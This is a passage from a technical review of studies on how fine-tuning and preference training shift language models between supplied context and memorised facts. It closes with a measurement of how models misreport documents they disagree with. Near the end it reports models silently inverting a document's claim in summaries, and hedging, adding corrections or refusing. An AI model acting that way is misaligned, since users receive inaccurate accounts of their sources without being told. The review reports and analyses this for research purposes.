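According to the theorem, M is higher after one update than before it or after two. If the context token adds g_C to the score of its answer and the subject token adds g_S to the score of the stored answer, then M = 1 / (1 + e^(g_S(1 − p) − g_C·p)). M always rises with p, and by Proposition 1, p is highest after the first update.

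Proposition 2 adds a memorised recall-only example to the data. The example has no context token, so at step 0 it leaves the push along θ_C unchanged and increases the push along θ_S, which strengthens attention to the subject. The proof requires the model to give the relation token some attention on such examples. They contain only the subject and the relation, so the subject can gain attention only from the relation. Under the starting assumption of zero attention on the relation, the extra push would be zero.

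This proposition is the closest to the rival explanation in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, that reliance falls because there are too few context-dependent examples. Proposition 1 does not require recall-only examples, which is consistent with the fall in reliance after tuning on only the Alpaca examples that have an input text.

In Proposition 3, the value matrix can change. After one update, the subject token of every context-critical example becomes more predictive of the answer, because the update strengthens each token's association with the right answer in proportion to its attention weight, and the subject had half the attention. The model therefore begins to memorise facts that only the context supplied.

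### An illustration with numbers

These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. There are ten possible answers and equal numbers of context-critical and redundant examples. On context-critical examples, the context token adds 8p to the right answer's score and the subject adds nothing. On redundant examples, the context token adds 4p and the subject adds 6(1 − p). Wrong answers score zero.

At p = 0.5, the right answer on a context-critical example scores 4, so its probability is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9), or 0.858. Raising p helps at a rate of 8 · (1 − 0.858), or 1.13. On a redundant example, the right answer scores 2 + 3 = 5, its probability is 0.943, and raising p hurts at a rate of 2 · (1 − 0.943), or 0.11. These rates are the sizes of m for the two kinds of example.

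At p = 0.9, the model is almost perfect on the context-critical examples, so their upward pull is only 0.05, while the redundant examples pull down at 0.24. The two pulls balance at about p = 0.75.

In this simplified version of training, each step moves p by 0.8 times the average of the two pulls. In the real model, the updates act on attention scores instead of p directly, which changes the speed but not the direction. The last column is M for the question about Russia, where Tokyo scores 4p and Moscow scores 6(1 − p).

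| Point in training | p | Upward pull | Downward pull | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.13 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| After one step | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| After two steps | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Balance | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Reliance on context rises sharply and then falls. It falls only because the first step is so large that it carries p past its balance point of 0.75. With a step of 0.1 instead of 0.8, p climbs from 0.50 towards 0.75 and stops there. It cannot then fall, because a single number moving downhill on a fixed loss in tiny steps never reverses direction.

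Goyal and colleagues' verbal explanation is that the redundant examples dominate training once the loss on the context-critical ones has fallen. In the illustration, this explains why p stops rising, but it doesn't by itself explain why p would decline.

### Where the fall comes from in the proofs

The appendix confirms that step size matters. Its proof of the second phase of Proposition 1 considers one update on the whole dataset and shows that some learning rate is large enough to make the next push negative. The proof relies on the factor p(1 − p) and never uses the fall in loss on the context-critical examples.

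Each example trains attention on its own context token slightly more than on the others, because the token has a part of its own as well as the shared one. After a large update, attention to the context is therefore closer to 1 on context-critical examples than on redundant ones. Their p(1 − p) is closer to zero, so their push dies away first and the redundant examples win. For a dataset of n examples, the gap that produces this effect is

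A₁ − A₂ = (2/n) · (m_C − m_R)

where m_C and m_R are the values of m for context-critical and redundant examples at the start. The gap halves when the dataset doubles, so the learning rate that the proof relies on grows in proportion to the number of examples.

A smaller step can be enough when a balance exists, as in the illustration. But the formal model is more restrictive than the illustration. It uses the same δ_C for both kinds of example and requires δ_M to be more than twice δ_C. Since δ_M cannot exceed 1, δ_C must be below one half. So while the value matrix is frozen, the model cannot give the right answer to a context-critical example a probability above one half, however much attention it gives the context.

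In a version that meets these conditions, the context adds 2p on both kinds of example, and the subject still adds 6(1 − p) on the redundant ones. That makes δ_C 0.45 and δ_M 0.98. At p = 0.5 the upward pull is 1.54 and the downward pull is 0.57. At p = 0.9 they are 1.20 and 1.80, and they balance near p = 0.77. The pattern still appears, but for a different reason. The upward pull weakens only slightly, while the downward pull triples because moving attention away from the subject cuts the model's probability of a right answer on the redundant examples from 0.86 to 0.55.

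The first phase also depends on a condition that doesn't always hold, which is that m_C is larger than the absolute value of m_R. The preprint's appendix presents a derivation of this condition, but it fails for some values that the definitions allow. For example, with 100,001 possible answers, δ_C = 0.001 and δ_M = 0.999, the context token is a hundred times better than chance, but m_C is about 4.6 and m_R about −6.9. Attention then moves towards the subject from the first update, and reliance on context never rises. If δ_C is 0.1 instead, m_C is about 9.3 and m_R about −0.8, and reliance on context does rise at first.

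So the proposition needs the extra condition that the context token is a fairly strong signal before tuning begins. This is plausible for real base models, which copy readily from their prompts.

### Memorisation as a second route

Proposition 3 shows how reliance on context can decline even with small steps. In the illustration with 8p and 4p, suppose tuning has taught the model something about the subjects of the context-critical examples, so that the subject token now adds 2(1 − p) to the right answer there. The context then matters less for these examples, and the balance falls from 0.75 to 0.64. If the subject adds 4(1 − p), the balance falls to 0.45, below its starting point. M for the question about Russia falls from 0.81 to 0.61 in the first case and to 0.19 in the second, compared with 0.27 before tuning.

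With memorisation, then, p can rise quickly towards the balance and then fall as the balance falls. The fall is gradual, as in the real training runs, and p can end below the base model's level. Proposition 3 supports only part of this, because it covers a single update and gives the direction of the change in the subject token. It doesn't show how large that change becomes or how it later affects attention.

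The timing in real runs also counts against this explanation. The upward pull weakens when the model meets a subject it has already memorised, which requires an example to repeat or share facts with another. Reliance on the quotations peaked before any example had repeated, so memorising individual tuning examples can't easily account for the peak. Such memorisation could contribute to a decline that continues into a second pass.

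Lee and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the effect is large. They found that models tuned with supporting text store less knowledge in their weights than models tuned without it. This is consistent with the proposition, which only requires that the subject token receive some of the credit, but a small effect would lower the balance only a little.

### What carries over to real networks

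The rise and fall of attention to the context in Llama-2-7B fits the theory, though Goyal and colleagues don't claim that it caused the change in answers. The filtering experiment also fits, because removing every redundant example in the one-layer model eliminates the downward pull, and attention to the context keeps rising.

The analysis relies on what Goyal and colleagues call "natural simplifying assumptions", and the theorem covers only two updates of a three-token model, while Llama-2-7B went through many more updates. A more direct test would be to track the loss on context-critical and redundant examples separately during a real run. If the verbal explanation is right, the loss on context-critical examples should drop steeply before reliance on context peaks. If the large-step version of the theory is right, reliance should fall less steeply with a smaller learning rate.

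Goyal and colleagues tried updating only the query and key matrices of a real model, which is close to the frozen value matrix in Proposition 1. They report that this improved reliance on context for some tasks but could lower scores on the standard benchmarks, and they suggest that the value matrices learn additional facts when they are updated too. This supports a role for memorisation, but it is weaker evidence about attention, since the proposition predicts a fall in reliance on context even when the value matrix stays fixed.

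*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) also links training data to attention. It tuned Qwen3-1.7B with eight documents per question, in a set-up much like Uzunoglu and colleagues'. When the documents came from the same field as the questions, the tuned model gave more attention to its context at test time in all four fields tested. The measure used the head in each layer with the most attention on the context. Because the study compares finished models, it can indicate how training data affect attention overall, but not whether attention rises and then falls during training.

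The biggest difference between the theory and real models is probably that the theory has only one attention head. The head's attention weights add up to 1, so attending more to the context means attending less to the subject. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses fine-tuning in a one-layer model with two heads, in which one head concentrates on the subject of the question. That head's value weights don't need to change, because pretraining has already stored the relevant facts. With more than one head, a model could attend to the subject with one and the context with another, and the two would compete when the heads' outputs are added together.

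The models that Pandere and colleagues examined do have separate context heads and memory heads. In such a model, tuning could change the result by strengthening one group's output without changing attention. Proposition 1 rules this out by design.

Setting attention on the relation token to zero is also a strong assumption. Goyal and colleagues justify it by arguing that the relation alone suggests little more than a uniform guess. But in a one-layer experiment in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, attention to the relation token grew to nearly 1 during fine-tuning, and attention to the subject fell to zero. The model's performance dropped steeply, although it still held the facts. Fine-tuning could therefore also make a model use its stored knowledge less by drawing attention to a token that carries neither answer.

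The theory is of little help in deciding how a model should treat a doubtful document. Each context is a single token with no source, date or supporting detail, so the one-layer model couldn't tell a true update from a planted falsehood using the input. Its reliance on context falls because memory is the better predictor on examples where context and memory agree. The decline doesn't involve scepticism, since the tuning data contain no false contexts.

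## Experiments that change the instruction data

In the one-layer model, reliance on context falls because of the examples used for tuning. Researchers can test this by tuning the same base model on different data and comparing the results, as Goyal and colleagues did when they removed the most predictable examples from Alpaca. Other researchers have added supporting text to the examples, tuned models on two kinds of data in turn, marked the examples that depend on context, or mixed in false passages.

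### The same instructions with and without supporting text

Lee and colleagues trained models on instruction examples that either came with relevant text or did not. An earlier version of their study, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), describes the method and gives detailed results. Standard tuning trains the model to predict the response from the instruction. The alternative, called CINGS after the title, puts a relevant passage just before the response and trains the model to predict only the response:

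standard loss = −Σ log P(token | instruction, earlier response tokens)

CINGS loss = −Σ log P(token | instruction, passage, earlier response tokens)

Both sums include only the response tokens, so the model is never trained to reproduce the passage. The passage is in the assistant's turn, as it was in the source dataset. Putting it in the user's turn gave similar or slightly worse results.

The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 29,000 examples, then tested them on 11 question sets with a passage supplied. NQ Conflict is one of two sets that they included because chat models often fail to use the supplied text on them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

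| Base model | 11 sets, standard | 11 sets, CINGS | NQ Conflict, standard | NQ Conflict, CINGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

CINGS did better in 28 of the 33 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. The gain averaged 15 points on NQ Conflict but only 2 on CORG, the other difficult set.

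On five of the sets, the researchers also asked the questions without a passage, and the CINGS models did only as well as the standard models or worse. The researchers' explanation, similar to that of Uzunoglu and colleagues, is that the model needs its stored knowledge less during training and gradually forgets some of it.

One variant used the same passages but also trained the model to predict them. The resulting model kept more stored knowledge and answered better without a passage, but used passages less when it had them. Since both versions trained on identical text, the difference must come from which tokens counted towards the loss. A dataset's effect on how much a model relies on passages therefore depends on both its contents and how developers train on it.

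The researchers also varied how the training facts related to what the model had already learned. Training on the original data, which mostly agreed with the model's stored knowledge, gave an average of 59.2 over the 11 sets. Training on data that contradicted this knowledge gave 53.6, and training on invented facts gave 49.1. The 59.2 matches the Llama 2 average in the table. If all three runs used Llama 2, training on contradicting data was barely better than standard tuning, and training on invented facts was worse.

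This seems to conflict with the account of Goyal and colleagues, in which a model learns to use context from the facts it cannot recall. But most of the 11 sets pair a question with a true passage, which favors a model that also knows the answer. An average over these sets doesn't isolate how often the model would follow a passage that contradicts its memory.

The effect of CINGS carried over to images, so the models had learned something more general than copying from text passages. The researchers used the tuned models as the language component of systems that describe pictures, and trained all the systems on the same image data. On one test, which they had changed to penalise invented details more heavily, the score of the system built on Llama 2 rose from 53.4 to 70.9. Across the three models, the gain was 18.1 points with the changed scoring and 8.8 with the original.

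On eight general tests, the CINGS models averaged 68.4 and the standard models 68.2. These short tests cover common sense, science and word prediction, and none requires a long, open-ended reply, so they probably wouldn't detect a decline in the quality of ordinary conversation.

Lee and colleagues propose keeping two models, one trained with context and one without, and choosing between them based on whether the prompt includes a document. They report that this was more robust overall than training a single model on both kinds of data. The developer has to store and maintain two sets of weights, although the earlier version of the paper suggests switching small adapters on one base model instead. This routing also doesn't detect false documents, so a prompt containing the passage about Tokyo would go to the model trained to depend on passages.

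### Tuning on documents and on instructions in turn

An older experiment measured how training on document tasks affects a chat model's general behaviour. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model tuned on conversations, on three tasks that require a supplied text: short answers from Wikipedia passages, full-sentence answers from web passages, and news summaries.

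Two scores measured faithfulness. For short answers, the score was 1 if the whole answer appeared word for word in the passages and 0 otherwise. For sentences and summaries, a second model estimated whether the source text supported each sentence. GPT-4 rated how well the model followed open-ended instructions that came without a document.

Faithfulness rose, but the instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Average response lengths in the document tasks range from 6 to 76 tokens, so the model might have scored lower only because it had learned to be brief. To check this, Wu and colleagues took a sample of prompts on which the score had fallen by 36.8% and kept only those where the new response was at most ten tokens longer than Vicuna's original. On these, the score still fell by 22.0%. Length may therefore explain some of the loss but not all of it, although prompts that already had short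 responses could also differ from the others in other ways.

Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in the opposite order, tuning the base model LLaMA-7B first on the document tasks and then on about 257,000 instruction examples, none of which came with a context. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on sentences and summaries fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The score for short extracted answers fell much less. The quality of the sentences and summaries, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32.

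Length could have explained the drop in faithfulness here too, because responses in the instruction data average 305 tokens and a longer reply has more room for unsupported statements. The researchers compared outputs no longer than the reference answer with outputs that exceeded it by more than 100 tokens. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, and more in the longer one.

The prompts for the document tasks told the model not to include information from outside the text, so the drop in faithfulness means the model followed this instruction less well, even though instruction training had raised its score on open-ended instructions. The training examples had no accompanying text, so they gave the model no practice at using only the text provided. A response could lose points for adding a true fact from memory. Because the test documents were ordinary, the results do not show whether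 the model would have become better or worse at rejecting a false passage.

Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the trade-off. These are the scores for Vicuna-7B after different kinds of further tuning:

| Further tuning | Faithfulness, sentences and summaries | Faithfulness, extracted answers | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
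| Document tasks and instructions, mixed | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then 2,000 selected responses | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The score of 0.10 in the first row makes Vicuna look worse than it was. Vicuna did not follow the researchers' prompt format before further tuning, and a full sentence containing the right answer scores zero if that sentence is not in the passage. Part of the rise to 0.92 therefore comes from a change in the form of the answers.

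The last row shows the researchers' own method. The mixed model writes several responses to each training prompt, and automatic judges score them:

score = task performance + 2 × (instruction following or faithfulness, depending on the prompt)

The best response to each prompt then becomes new training data. The method raised faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.92 without lowering the instruction-following score. On a summarisation set left out of training, faithfulness rose from 0.80 to 0.95. However, the same faithfulness measure selected the responses and produced the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to score well on that measure, a risk that Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

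Wu and colleagues report more favorable results for a single mixed model than Lee and colleagues do, but they tested only how well it followed instructions and kept to documents. Lee and colleagues also tested what a model can answer without a document. A mixed model could do well on the first two tests and still answer less well without a document than a model trained without context.

### Marking the examples that need their context

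*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* describes a method for developers who don't want to discard examples or train two models. Wang and colleagues keep the whole dataset and add a special token to the end of a user's instruction when the response depends heavily on the user's text. The model should then learn to associate the token with reading that text closely, and a user can add it to a prompt when the answer should come from a document.

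To decide which examples get the token, they compute a score from the attention of a small reference model, a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama tuned on ShareGPT:

s(Y) = (1/|Y|) · Σ over tokens y in Y of [ max over heads h of Σ over user tokens x of Att_h(y, x) ]

Y is the response, |Y| is its length in tokens, and Att_h(y, x) is the weight that head h puts on the user's token x when processing the response token y. For each response token, the formula sums each head's weight on all the user's text so far, takes the largest sum, and averages the results over the response. For speed, the researchers use only the heads of one middle layer.

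Suppose a response has three tokens and the layer has two heads. One head puts weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on the user's text, and the other puts 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The largest weights for each token are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so the score is their average, 0.67. This is above the cut-off of 0.6, so the example would get the token, though neither head averages more than 0.6.

At that cut-off, only 10% to 23% of the examples qualified, depending on the dataset. The user's text includes the question, so a response that closely follows a detailed request can pass even with no document in the prompt. The score also comes from one small model, and a larger one may already have learned some of the answers.

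They tuned three base models on three datasets, with and without the token, and added the token to every test prompt for the models trained with it. Each cell in the table gives the result for standard tuning, then for tuning with the token. The needle score is the share of keywords recalled from the inserted sentence, SQuAD is the percentage of responses containing the right answer, and MT-Bench is GPT-4's average rating of replies to general instructions.

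| Dataset and base model | Needle | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.985 → 0.992 | 59.7 → 62.1 | 3.73 → 3.74 |
| ShareGPT, Llama-2-7B | 0.338 → 0.701 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| ShareGPT, Llama-3-8B | 0.896 → 0.940 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 7.44 → 7.16 |
| UltraChat, TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 73.0 → 74.5 | 3.90 → 4.11 |
| UltraChat, Llama-2-7B | 0.985 → 0.973 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
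| UltraChat, Llama-3-8B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 7.24 → 6.85 |
| WizardLM, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.925 → 0.993 | 60.5 → 63.4 | 4.28 → 4.30 |
| WizardLM, Llama-2-7B | 0.738 → 0.925 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.78 → 6.23 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3-8B | 0.985 → 0.987 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 7.11 → 7.53 |

SQuAD scores improved in all nine runs, by 1.6 points on average. The needle score improved in six, stayed perfect in two and fell slightly in one. The score on DROP, the reading test that also requires arithmetic, improved in five, stayed the same in two and fell by less than a point in two.

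Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT had both the largest needle gain and the largest MT-Bench loss. ShareGPT also had the smallest share of examples with the token, at 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the token may pick up other traits of the examples it marks, such as their style, and that this is worse when those examples are a small subset unlike the rest. On WizardLM, which had the largest share, at 23%, MT-Bench improved for all three models.

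A user who wants a poem or general advice would leave the token out, so the MT-Bench losses may overstate how much performance would suffer in practice. Testing the same models without the token would settle that. Another drawback of the method is that someone must decide when to add the token. An application that always supplies documents could add it automatically, but the model would then be told to rely on every document, good or bad.

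### Adding false passages

If the problem is that context and memory usually agree in the training data, a developer could add examples in which they disagree and the context's answer is labelled correct. Goyal and colleagues tried this with Natural Questions passages in which software had replaced the true answer with another name. In their one-layer model, such an example might pair the subject Thailand with the context Chiang Mai and reward the answer Chiang Mai. Attending to the subject makes the model more likely to be wrong on this example, so training on it shifts attention towards the context.

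The invented numbers from the earlier illustration give a rough idea of how much of this data might be needed. In that illustration, p, the attention on the context, settled at about 0.75. Suppose that on the new examples the context adds 4p to the score of its answer and the subject adds 6(1 − p) to the score of the stored answer. If the new examples amount to 1% of the original data, p settles at about 0.77. If they amount to 10%, p settles at about 0.92, and the context's share of the probability in the question about Russia rises from 0.81 to 0.96.

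The real runs showed a similar contrast. When Goyal and colleagues added false passages equal to 10% of Alpaca, reliance on the altered biographies improved notably. In TULU, where false passages made up only 1% of the sample, the improvement was minimal and reliance continued to decline. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the share of false passages may not be the only reason.

Reliance on the context did not improve for the quotations in either run. The biographies resemble the added passages because both were made by swapping names, whereas a quotation prompt asks the model to end a famous saying with an unexpected word. In the one-layer model, extra attention to the context should help with every kind of conflict. Reliance improved on only one kind, which suggests that training taught something narrower, such as how to handle passages with swapped names.

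Adding the false passages to Alpaca hurt performance on ordinary documents, lowering accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Adding them to TULU made no significant difference. SQuAD's passages contain the answer word for word, so a model that had learned to read more closely should have done at least as well as before. Goyal and colleagues reason that the added examples discourage factually correct answers, which are the answers SQuAD's passages support. The model may have learned to avoid answers it knew to be true, even when the passage confirmed them. The software also missed some mentions of the true name, so some training passages would have contradicted themselves, which could have taught the model to read badly. In the CINGS experiment, the average was similarly lower after training on data that contradicted the model's knowledge (53.6) than after training on the original data (59.2).

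Their other remedy was to update only the query and key matrices, without changing the data. This improved the model's reliance on the world-events passages but not on the biographies or the quotations. The model also scored lower on the standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the restriction on what it could learn.

### How far the data decide the direction

These experiments are good evidence that instruction tuning can raise or lower a model's reliance on context, depending on the content of the tuning data. With the same base model and the same instructions, adding passages to the examples raised accuracy on NQ Conflict by 12 to 21 points. Tuning on instructions without context lowered faithfulness in a model that had been trained on documents, and mixing the two kinds of data largely prevented the drop.

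Adding more examples with documents is not enough, however. Goyal and colleagues saw reliance on the passage rise and then fall during training even on SQuAD, where every example has a passage. They stopped the fall by removing the examples that the model could answer without the passage. This finding and the CINGS result can both be true, because the CINGS study, like the Qwen3 runs of Uzunoglu and colleagues, compared only finished models and so would not have shown a rise and fall during training.

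Goyal and colleagues found the early rise in reliance with every instruction dataset they tried, so the data mix may mainly affect what happens afterward. Only their experiments followed models from the untuned base. The other studies show that one kind of data produces more reliance than another, but not whether either kind raises or lowers reliance compared with the untuned model.

Differences in data could also explain why Qwen3-8B was an exception in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. Testing this would require retuning the base model on Alibaba's data with parts removed. Released chat models have usually had preference training too, and developers can change the outcome again at that stage by rebuilding the pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

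None of the remedies teaches a model which documents to believe. A remedy may make the model follow true documents more often, by u points, but also make it keep a right answer against false documents less often, by r points. It then improves accuracy on conflicts only if the document is right in more than r / (u + r) of them. If u is 15 and r is 30, for example, the document must be right in more than two thirds of conflicts. The experiments measured parts of u, mostly with true passages or with passages whose answer counted as correct by design. They did not measure r, so a developer choosing among these remedies would have to test separately how the tuned model handles false documents.

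## Preference training followed stage by stage

Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, come with a checkpoint from each stage of tuning, so researchers can compare the same model just before and just after preference training.

*Tulu 3* (2024) lists four checkpoints at each of three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). These are the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so a difference between the SFT and DPO checkpoints comes from the DPO stage. The training data are also public, so outsiders can repeat a stage with some of the data removed.

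A few other model families also have a checkpoint for each stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, used OLMo 2 7B, whose stages come in the same order as Tulu 3's, and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO. It also used a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints does not show what a stage would do on its own, because each stage starts from a model that earlier stages have changed. For this reason, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or by GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 pipelines, RLVR always follows DPO, so they show only how RLVR affects a model already trained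 with DPO.

### Pairs of documents that differ in one claim

Zahraei and colleagues used these checkpoints to find out when models begin to misreport documents they disagree with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Each document is several paragraphs long, averaging 264 words, and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The two documents in a pair differ only in the claim, such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun or the Sun orbits the Earth. They are written formally so that no obvious sign of poor quality would justify distrusting them.

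Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics, including health and science misinformation and stereotypes about social groups. Another 248 cover facts and mathematics, and the remaining 306 cover contested questions in history, politics and science.

The main prompt asks the model to summarise the document in one sentence. A second language model, Qwen-2.5 32B, then sorts each summary into one of eight kinds:

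| Kind of output | What the summary does | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | Gives the claim at its original strength | Faithful |
| Separate disclaimer | Gives the claim, then adds a note, set apart, that it may be wrong | Faithful |
| Hedging | Weakens the claim, for instance from "confirmed" to "claims" | Unfaithful |
| Editorial label | Inserts a judgement such as "falsely" | Unfaithful |
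| Appended correction | Gives the claim, then contradicts it | Unfaithful |
| Reframing | Treats the document as fiction, satire or a thought experiment | Unfaithful |
| Refusal | Gives no summary | Unfaithful |
| Silent inversion | Gives the opposite claim as though the document had made it | Unfaithful |

If a document reports a study confirming that 2 + 2 = 5, a summary that the study confirmed 2 + 2 = 4 is a silent inversion, because the reader can't tell that anything changed.

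After DPO, Tulu-3 8B reported 96.2% of the agreeing documents faithfully (904 of 940) and 70.1% of the disagreeing ones (659 of 940). Its FaithGap, the difference between these rates, was 26.1 points. The model was faithful only to the agreeing document in 276 pairs and only to the disagreeing one in 31, and the difference of 245 pairs out of 940 accounts for the gap.

To check the judge, five people labelled 100 outputs using the same rubric. They agreed closely, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.952 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.869 on which of the eight kinds it was. Their majority vote matched the judge's labels for faithfulness on all 100 outputs and for kind on 99. The sample is small, and Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that it came from one model.

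Agreement with the rubric doesn't show that the rubric is right. It counts "according to the document" as hedging, although a careful summary of a doubtful source might well use those words. An appended correction is also hard to distinguish from a separate disclaimer. Part of the FaithGap may therefore reflect defensible reporting, but this doesn't apply to silent inversions.

The measure also assumes that every model would agree with the researchers about which claims are true. The researchers wrote the first claims by hand, had another model write more and reviewed the results, but they do not describe first asking each tested model for its own answer. The assumption is safe for claims about the Earth and the Sun, but less safe for the answer to a hard integral.

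### The gap after SFT, DPO and RLVR

These are the results for the one-sentence summary:

| Model | FaithGap: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Disagreeing documents reported faithfully: SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 89.6% | 70.1% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 92.9% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 94.3% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 86.6% | 71.9% | 75.9% |

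All four models reported at least 95.9% of the agreeing documents faithfully at every stage, so DPO did not make them worse at summarising in general. The whole change came from documents whose claims the models had reason to reject.

RLVR narrowed the gap by 2.9 points in Tulu-3 8B and by 3.7 in OLMo-3 32B, and left the other two almost unchanged. Such small effects are plausible, since RLVR's reward does not depend on reporting a source. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes running RLVR for 1,000 steps directly on a 7B SFT checkpoint, without DPO. The resulting model did not outscore the one that had DPO first on any of the benchmarks compared. Measuring the FaithGap of both would show whether skipping DPO changes the gap that remains after RLVR.

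Zahraei and colleagues also express the effect as a ratio, up to 7.4 times in Tulu-3 70B, but the ratios are large mainly because the gap after SFT was small. With other prompts, it was not always small. The researchers repeated the test with an instruction to reason before summarising and with three other output formats: a one-sentence answer to a question about what the study concluded, a choice of whether the document supports a claim, and a near-verbatim extract of the conclusion. Each cell gives the FaithGap after SFT and then after DPO:

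| Format | Tulu-3 8B | Tulu-3 70B | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
| Reasoning, then summary | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
| Answer to a question | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Does the document support the claim? | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
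| Extract | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap rose at DPO in 17 of the 20 cases, but the size of the change varied. When Tulu-3 8B answered a question about the document, the gap was already 26.3 points after SFT, and DPO lowered it slightly. After SFT, that model reported disagreeing documents unfaithfully, though its one-sentence summaries hardly showed this. A version whose SFT data lacked the safety examples had a gap of 24.4 points in the question format, so those examples explain little of the gap.

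The question format is closest to RAG, but its prompt still tells the model to report what the study concluded and leave out its own knowledge. The stage results are therefore evidence about context faithfulness. They don't show whether DPO also makes models better at resisting false documents when the user wants the truth.

### How the failures change at DPO

The largest change was in Tulu-3 70B on safety topics. After SFT, the model reported 90.9% of the 386 disagreeing documents faithfully and silently inverted 6.2% (about 24). After DPO, it reported 36.3% faithfully and inverted 46.9% (181).

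Zahraei and colleagues interpret this as DPO training away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. The numbers better fit a simpler description, in which DPO produced many more failures and about three quarters of the new ones were silent inversions, already the most common failure on safety topics after SFT. Hedging rose slightly, from 2.3% to 4.9%, and the SFT model used no separate disclaimers that DPO could have removed.

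OLMo-3 32B's failures were easier to notice. On safety topics, its faithful reports fell from 83.2% to 55.4% at DPO. Silent inversions rose from 6.7% to 18.7%, hedging from 9.3% to 15.0%, and appended corrections from 0.8% to 10.6%. A user would notice the hedging and corrections, which made up more than half of the new failures. RLVR did not make Tulu-3 8B's failures more visible. The model's overall gap narrowed at that stage, but its silent inversions on safety topics went from 37.8% to 39.6%.

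The formal style of the documents seems to matter for inversion. Seven released chat models, none of them from Tulu or OLMo, were also tested on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The models misreported 37% to 46% of the posts when asked for a direct summary, but only two of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. The most common failure was hedging. The posts average 38 words and make their claims less forcefully than the invented studies do. The 46.9% inversion rate therefore applies to confident, official-sounding documents and is not an estimate for ordinary use.

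Among released models, bigger ones had a larger FaithGap for direct summaries. For example, the gap was 7.2 points in the 8B chat version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points in the 70B version. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points. It reported 99.0% of agreeing documents and 66.7% of disagreeing ones faithfully. When it was told to reason first, those rates fell to 42.4% and 10.3%, but the gap was almost the same, 32.1 points. In about 65% of its reasoning texts on disagreeing documents, the model argued that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy before declining to report it as written. GPT-4o's most common failure was to change the claim without mentioning this in its reasoning. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4o has public checkpoints, so these results can't be attributed to a particular training stage.

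### Safety topics and plain facts

A retrieved page with a wrong date or an outdated chief executive has little in common with a study "proving" a racial stereotype. The headline gap mixes the two, so it has to be split by topic. These are the FaithGaps for the one-sentence summary after SFT, DPO and RLVR:

| Model | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 10.8 → 52.4 → 47.9 | 6.1 → 21.0 → 15.7 | 0.6 → −3.0 → −1.9 |
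| Tulu-3 70B | 7.5 → 63.4 → 64.8 | 5.7 → 21.0 → 19.4 | −1.0 → −1.3 → −0.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.9 → 17.6 → 18.4 | 9.7 → 13.7 → 15.3 | 0.0 → 1.3 → 0.0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 16.8 → 44.3 → 37.0 | 17.8 → 26.2 → 23.8 | 2.3 → −1.3 → −1.3 |

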